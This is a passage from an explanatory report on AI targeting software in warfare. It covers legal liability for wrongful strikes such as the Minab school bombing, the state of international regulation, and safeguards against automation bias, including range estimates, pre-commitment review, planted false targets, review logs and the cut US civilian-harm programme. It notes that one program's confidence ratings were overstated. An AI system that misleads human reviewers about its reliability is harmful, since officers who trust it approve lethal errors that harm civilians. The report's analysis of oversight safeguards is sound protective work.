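The claim about what happened after the strikes has a less certain legal basis. No treaty clearly requires a force to review the harm from each attack. Just Security derives such a duty from the obligation to take constant care to spare civilians, and 88 states have endorsed a non-binding declaration that supports tracking civilian casualties. Even if reviews are optional, a military that never compares its estimates with the results will struggle to show that relying on those estimates was reasonable.

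### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike?

Blanchard and Bruun note that states agree responsibility for these decisions cannot pass from people to a machine. But software can make it hard to establish which people are responsible. Designers, data staff, analysts and commanders may all have contributed to one recommendation, and it may be impossible to reconstruct why the program made it.

#### The approving officer

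Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. If software labels a civilian as a fighter and an officer sincerely believes it, the officer intends to attack a fighter. That mistake can rule out the crime even if it was careless. Knowing that the software is wrong about one name in ten is also different from knowing that a particular man is a civilian.

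Some courts have not required full knowledge. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough. That standard might cover an officer who saw a serious risk and approved the strike anyway. Lawyers generally read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness.

The requirement of knowledge gives officers an incentive not to check the target's file. An officer who opens it, notices signs that the target is a civilian and approves the strike anyway is easier to convict than one who never opens it. Military discipline can partly counter this incentive, because armed forces can punish neglect of duty without proving a war crime.

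#### The commander who set the pace

A commander who gives officers 20 seconds to review each name may be more to blame than the officers who follow the instruction. The Rome Statute makes military commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to act. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the rule applies only if subordinates committed a crime, and reviewers who sincerely trusted the software may not have committed one.

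A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly for ordering the attacks. A commander who orders strikes on 1,000 people, knowing that 10% are wrongly listed as fighters, knows that about 100 are civilians, though not which ones. Whether that counts as intending to attack civilians is unsettled. The commander could answer that every strike was meant for a fighter, but this is less convincing if the commander refused easy checks of the names.

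#### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a claimant does not have to prove what any officer believed or which of the many people involved made the decisive error. An article in Just Security argues that a force can breach the duty to gather intelligence through negligence or inaction. The claimant must still show that the force did less than was feasible, because an unavoidable mistake is not a violation.

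Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the central question for the Minab inquiry would be whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The United States could therefore be responsible for the strike on the school even if no individual committed a crime.

Finding a court that can hear the claim is harder. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

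#### The developer

Some of those families had also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat. Prosecuting a developer's staff would also be difficult, because under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime is generally liable only if their purpose was to facilitate it.

Human Rights Watch relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflicts. The principles are not legally binding, but a company that concealed a known error rate would be in a much worse position than one that disclosed it to a military that ignored the warning.

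### The rules in December 2026

American policy barely addresses software that only advises. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A program that recommends targets to a person does not clearly count as either unless it is part of a weapon. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 apply similar wording to the use of AI more generally, so they probably cover decision-support software. Neither document defines "appropriate".

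Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using AI lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Under that position, officers cannot excuse themselves by blaming the program, but it does not specify how much they must check before approving a strike.

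Additional Protocol I also requires its members to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It is unclear whether this requirement covers decision-support software. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that it does when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons.

The United Nations discusses military AI separately from autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). They reached no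 consensus, though most thought further talks would be useful.

International efforts to regulate autonomous weapons have gone further. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules, with five against and nine abstaining, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| | AI in military decisions | Autonomous weapons |
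|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted against the 2025 resolution and did not attend in June | Voted against the 2026 resolution; proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text |
| Russia | Voted against; opposed any binding measures in June | Voted against |
| Israel | Voted against | Voted against |
| China | Neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained | Abstained; says it will support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe |
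| ICRC | Warns that the software may undermine the judgement the law requires | Wants bans on unpredictable systems and on those that target people |
| Human Rights Watch | Wants an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions | Wants a binding treaty |

A conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva then had to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of regulation.

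A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven or Lavender, because a person formally approves their recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively accepts the output. Whether a treaty covered such a case would depend on whether it defined human control as formal approval alone or also required that the person had enough time and information to decide.

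## Which safeguards make estimates and reviews more reliable?

Many of the errors behind the strikes described so far were ordinary, such as relying on an outdated label, underestimating how many people were in a house or approving a strike within seconds. People have proposed remedies for most of these errors, and few need new technology. There is little published evidence of how well the remedies work in targeting, and for some the most useful studies come from other professions.

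### A range beside the number

If strikes estimated to cause about 20 casualties have usually caused between 5 and 40, the analyst could report that range beside the single figure. A strike would then go to a higher commander when the top of the range exceeds the casualty limit. This would catch many of the underestimates that are missed when the limit applies only to the single figure.

Applying the limit to the top of the range sends more strikes to a superior for approval. If the limit is 20 and ranges reach twice the estimate, every strike with an estimate above 10 needs that approval, and some targets will leave while the superior decides.

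Staff also need to agree on what their terms for certainty mean. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm required the Joint Staff to standardise these terms. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's work might not fully meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disputed this finding.

### Checking predictions against results

An analyst can invent a range as easily as a single number, so a reliable range has to be based on records of how earlier estimates turned out. The Pentagon could have kept these records on a platform the Army was developing to store civilian-harm reports in a standard form. Developers had finished three of five test releases, and the platform was due to be first used on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it before then.

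In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents by July.

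Investigating a random sample of strikes would show the usual error but could easily miss the worst cases. Most of the 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon accepts from its 2025 campaign in Yemen came from two strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). A random sample of 50 of the campaign's 339 recorded strikes would have had only a 27% chance of including at least one of those two. Investigators would also have to examine every strike that drew a credible allegation, and analyse the two groups separately.

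These steps don't delay a strike, but they do require investigators. When investigators can't visit a site, they have to rely on satellite images, hospital records and whatever outside groups collect.

### Expiry dates for target records

Several people reviewed the Minab site after 2019 and the label stayed wrong, so telling staff to review old targets more often is not enough. A stricter rule would give every target record an expiry date. After that date, planners could not put the target on a strike list until a named analyst had confirmed the building's use from recent images and from a source outside the targeting database. Any analyst who doubted a label could freeze the record immediately.

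A school on the no-strike list should stay protected even if nobody has checked its entry for years, because bombing a school by mistake kills children, which is a worse error than sparing a weapons store. Analysts re-checking the list should mainly look for new schools and clinics missing from it. They should also revisit buildings that lost their civilian record after a period of military use.

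Old software makes this harder. The Decoder reports that the main American target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Since Minab, Central Command has used more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. But Maven can't correct the authoritative database, so its warnings help only if somebody acts on them.

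Comparing targets with public maps probably offers the most protection for the least effort of all the measures. If 1,000 targets included two with badly wrong labels, and the comparison flagged both along with 5% of the correct ones, analysts would have about 52 files to examine. At two hours per file, ten people could finish in one long day. The comparison would very likely have flagged the school in Minab, because online maps labelled it, but it would miss a school that appears on no map.

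### Watching a home before striking it

Public maps don't show who is sleeping in a house, and both the population tables and Israel's phone-based method can be badly wrong when families crowd together. A drone crew could check by recording who enters and leaves over a full day and night, then looking again just before the strike. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams used to do related work. They mapped a target's civilian surroundings, assessed who was present and proposed less dangerous ways to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

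Observing 100 houses for 24 hours each takes 2,400 drone-hours. That would occupy 20 drones continuously for five days, and some of the fighters will have moved on by then.

Observation also misses people who never go outside. Even long observation does little to protect bystanders if everyone is watching for signs of a bomb, as in Kabul. One crew member should therefore only count civilians. Where nobody can watch, planners could assume that a house is crowded instead of assuming average occupancy, which would mean referring more strikes to a higher authority or cancelling them.

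Software could take over some of the preparation. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. But nobody has published how many shelters or clinics the faster assessments missed.

### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

The software could hide its label and score until an officer has examined the images and intercepts and recorded an answer, so that the officer's view is independent. If the officer's answer differs from the software's label, the file would go to a colleague.

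Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer working this way is right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the software's. The reviewer would dispute about 43 of the wrong targets and 142 of the right ones, so a colleague would have to examine 185 files. The reviewer would miss about seven wrong targets.

The military experiments on automation bias never varied whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's, so they can't show whether the order matters. The closest evidence comes from a medical study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Fogliato and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task.

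The method seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The same radiologists were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the tool, which is a good reason to refer such disagreements to a colleague automatically.

### Limits on how fast people approve

Limiting each reviewer to 40 targets in a ten-hour shift allows 15 minutes per target. A force with 1,000 proposals a day would need 25 reviewers, and a force with only ten would have to set aside 600 proposals. Commanders would then have to choose which targets matter most, which they can avoid doing when approval takes seconds.

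Software could instead enforce a minimum time for each file, but that is easier to defeat, because a tired officer can open the file and wait. Neither rule guarantees attention, since people in the drone experiment deferred to the robot even without time pressure.

Any limit needs an exemption for targets such as a launcher about to fire. Someone should count how often commanders use the exemption, because the limit has little effect if half the strikes are exempt.

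### Planted false targets

Commanders could slip files with known errors into the ordinary queue to measure what share of wrong targets reviewers catch. If a reviewer approves one, the system records the miss and blocks the file.

Airport security has long used this method. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener about the test. The studies of automation bias described earlier include no published military test of this kind.

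Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find target objects in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers face a similar task when their software is usually right, because its errors are rare.

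If 40 reviewers each received one planted test file a day, they would complete 1,200 tests in a month, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about two percentage points. For a single reviewer, the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to justify promoting or punishing anyone. If each reviewer handled 40 files a shift, the tests would take up 2.5% of their time.

A technical block must keep fake targets from ever reaching an aircraft, so that safety doesn't depend on somebody's memory. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches a hospital with a red cross on its roof might still miss an old label like the one in Minab.

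### Training

West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public in a study that Michael Horowitz worked on. He told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

The cadets were also more likely to check the tool's confidence rating, which is a good habit only if the rating matches the tool's accuracy. The 2021 Air Force program's ratings were too high, so an officer who had learned to check them would have trusted the software more.

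Beyond general lessons about AI, the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. The Army reopened a school for red teams, people whose job is to challenge a plan and ask whether the target could be innocent. The DoD Inspector General counts both as progress, but that doesn't show they reduced errors. The Army later stopped funding the red-team instructors.

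Kahn and colleagues recommend combining training with better design and procedures. Training alone would do little to help an officer whose commander allows 20 seconds to review each name.

### Records of what the reviewer saw

Without taking any of the reviewer's time, software can save the score, program version and image dates that were on the screen, along with which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. For Minab, a log like this would show what Maven displayed about the site.

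It would also weaken the legal incentive to leave a target's file closed, because investigators could see that the officer had never opened it.

Officers who fear punishment may learn to click through every document without reading it. Supervisors could detect this by comparing the logs with the planted errors, since an officer who opens every document but catches none of the errors is probably not reading.

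### The American civilian-harm programme

For about three years, the United States tried to build several of these safeguards into its military. The defence secretary ordered a plan in January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike, and the Department of Defense released its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. The plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives. It provided for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to handle analysis and training, teams to inform commanders about civilian life in a war zone, cells to assess reported harm, and red teams to challenge mistaken identifications.

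The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) made this standing policy for military operations that can harm civilians, except detention operations. The Joint Chiefs added their own instruction in July 2024 and updated the joint targeting manual that September. By October, the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts, according to the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2024).

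The Pentagon had not fully completed any of the programme's 11 objectives when the schedule ended in September 2025. By February that year, it had mostly completed seven and partly completed the other four. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

By then the programme was being dismantled. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth, who considered it "woke", asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing everything. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut and two refused all three options, according to Defense One. Central Command's leaders warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification", while the Army's leaders favoured abolishing the programme. The cuts went much deeper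 than the commanders had advised.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 according to Defense One, 10 according to The Intercept | 1 |

The centre still exists partly because formally closing it requires congressional approval, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. Money was not much of a reason for the cuts, since all the civilian-harm work together had cost around $80 million a year, or less than $6,000 for each munition that Cooper counted in Iran.

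In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. In August Defense One still described the revival as only a possibility. In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of the international forum on civilian harm it had founded with the Netherlands, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. The Pentagon says it remains committed to its responsibilities, and Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October.

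It is hard to say how many lives the programme saved, because it was fully staffed only briefly and commanders were free to ignore it. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. The best evidence in the programme's favour is that commanders who had worked with it wanted to keep it, although its staff sometimes argued against their strikes.

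### A mandatory pause after grave harm

All these measures would let a campaign continue while people fix its faults. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes stopping part of it. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved would be suspended from comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approvals would follow, along with a public account of the system's part in the strike. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service's failures exceed an agreed limit.

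The ICRC has more mildly recommended that forces re-test or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. Congress has not gone as far as either. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and strike recommendations, but it does not require an automatic pause.

Another provision would give the committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Officials could put off that deadline by delaying the report's completion. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the nearly finished report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A deadline that runs from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

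Pausing an AI system could also leave the cause of an error in place. Switching off Maven after Minab would not have corrected the false labels in the database. It would make more sense to suspend strikes that share the suspected fault, such as those on fixed sites that nobody has checked against recent images. This would also delay fewer strikes. Maven supported nearly all American strikes in Iran, so suspending it everywhere for three days, at the war's early pace of about 340 strikes a day, could have delayed around 1,000.

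The rule would also need a trigger from outside the military. If a pause begins only when the military admits grave harm, commanders have one more reason not to admit it.

### What if the enemy ignores all this?

Hegseth argued that the civilian-harm programme was at odds with "maximum lethality". The serious worry behind the slogan is that safeguards slow only the side that uses them. An enemy can also exploit them. For example, a fighter can move every 20 hours if crews must watch a house for a day before striking it. If civilian deaths trigger a pause, an enemy losing the air war gains from having civilians nearby or from faking evidence of civilian deaths.

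Joint Staff and command officials told the Inspector General that hitting the wrong target wastes a weapon, leaves the real target standing and diverts staff to deal with the consequences. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command in President Trump's first term, told NPR (2025) that enough civilian harm "can actually undermine the mission". Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems are mainly meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and do not address whether more strikes bring success.

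Safeguards differ a great deal in how likely they are to delay a correct strike and let the target escape. Training, logs, planted errors and checks on old records happen before a strike or alongside it, so they give an enemy very little to exploit. Day-long observation and caps on approvals do let targets escape. A commander facing an army with hundreds of mobile launchers would be right to exempt the launchers from both. An exemption would be much harder to justify for a junior fighter who sleeps at home every night. The risk of faked evidence is a reason to have independent investigators confirm the harm quickly, and to let defensive fire continue during a pause.

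Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) note in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that the 2022 plan called for the military to be ready to limit civilian harm in any operating environment, including large wars. Such readiness requires people who already know the work. The plan included career tracks and skill codes so that the Pentagon could find these people and expand its teams quickly in a major conflict, but these were unfinished when the cuts began.
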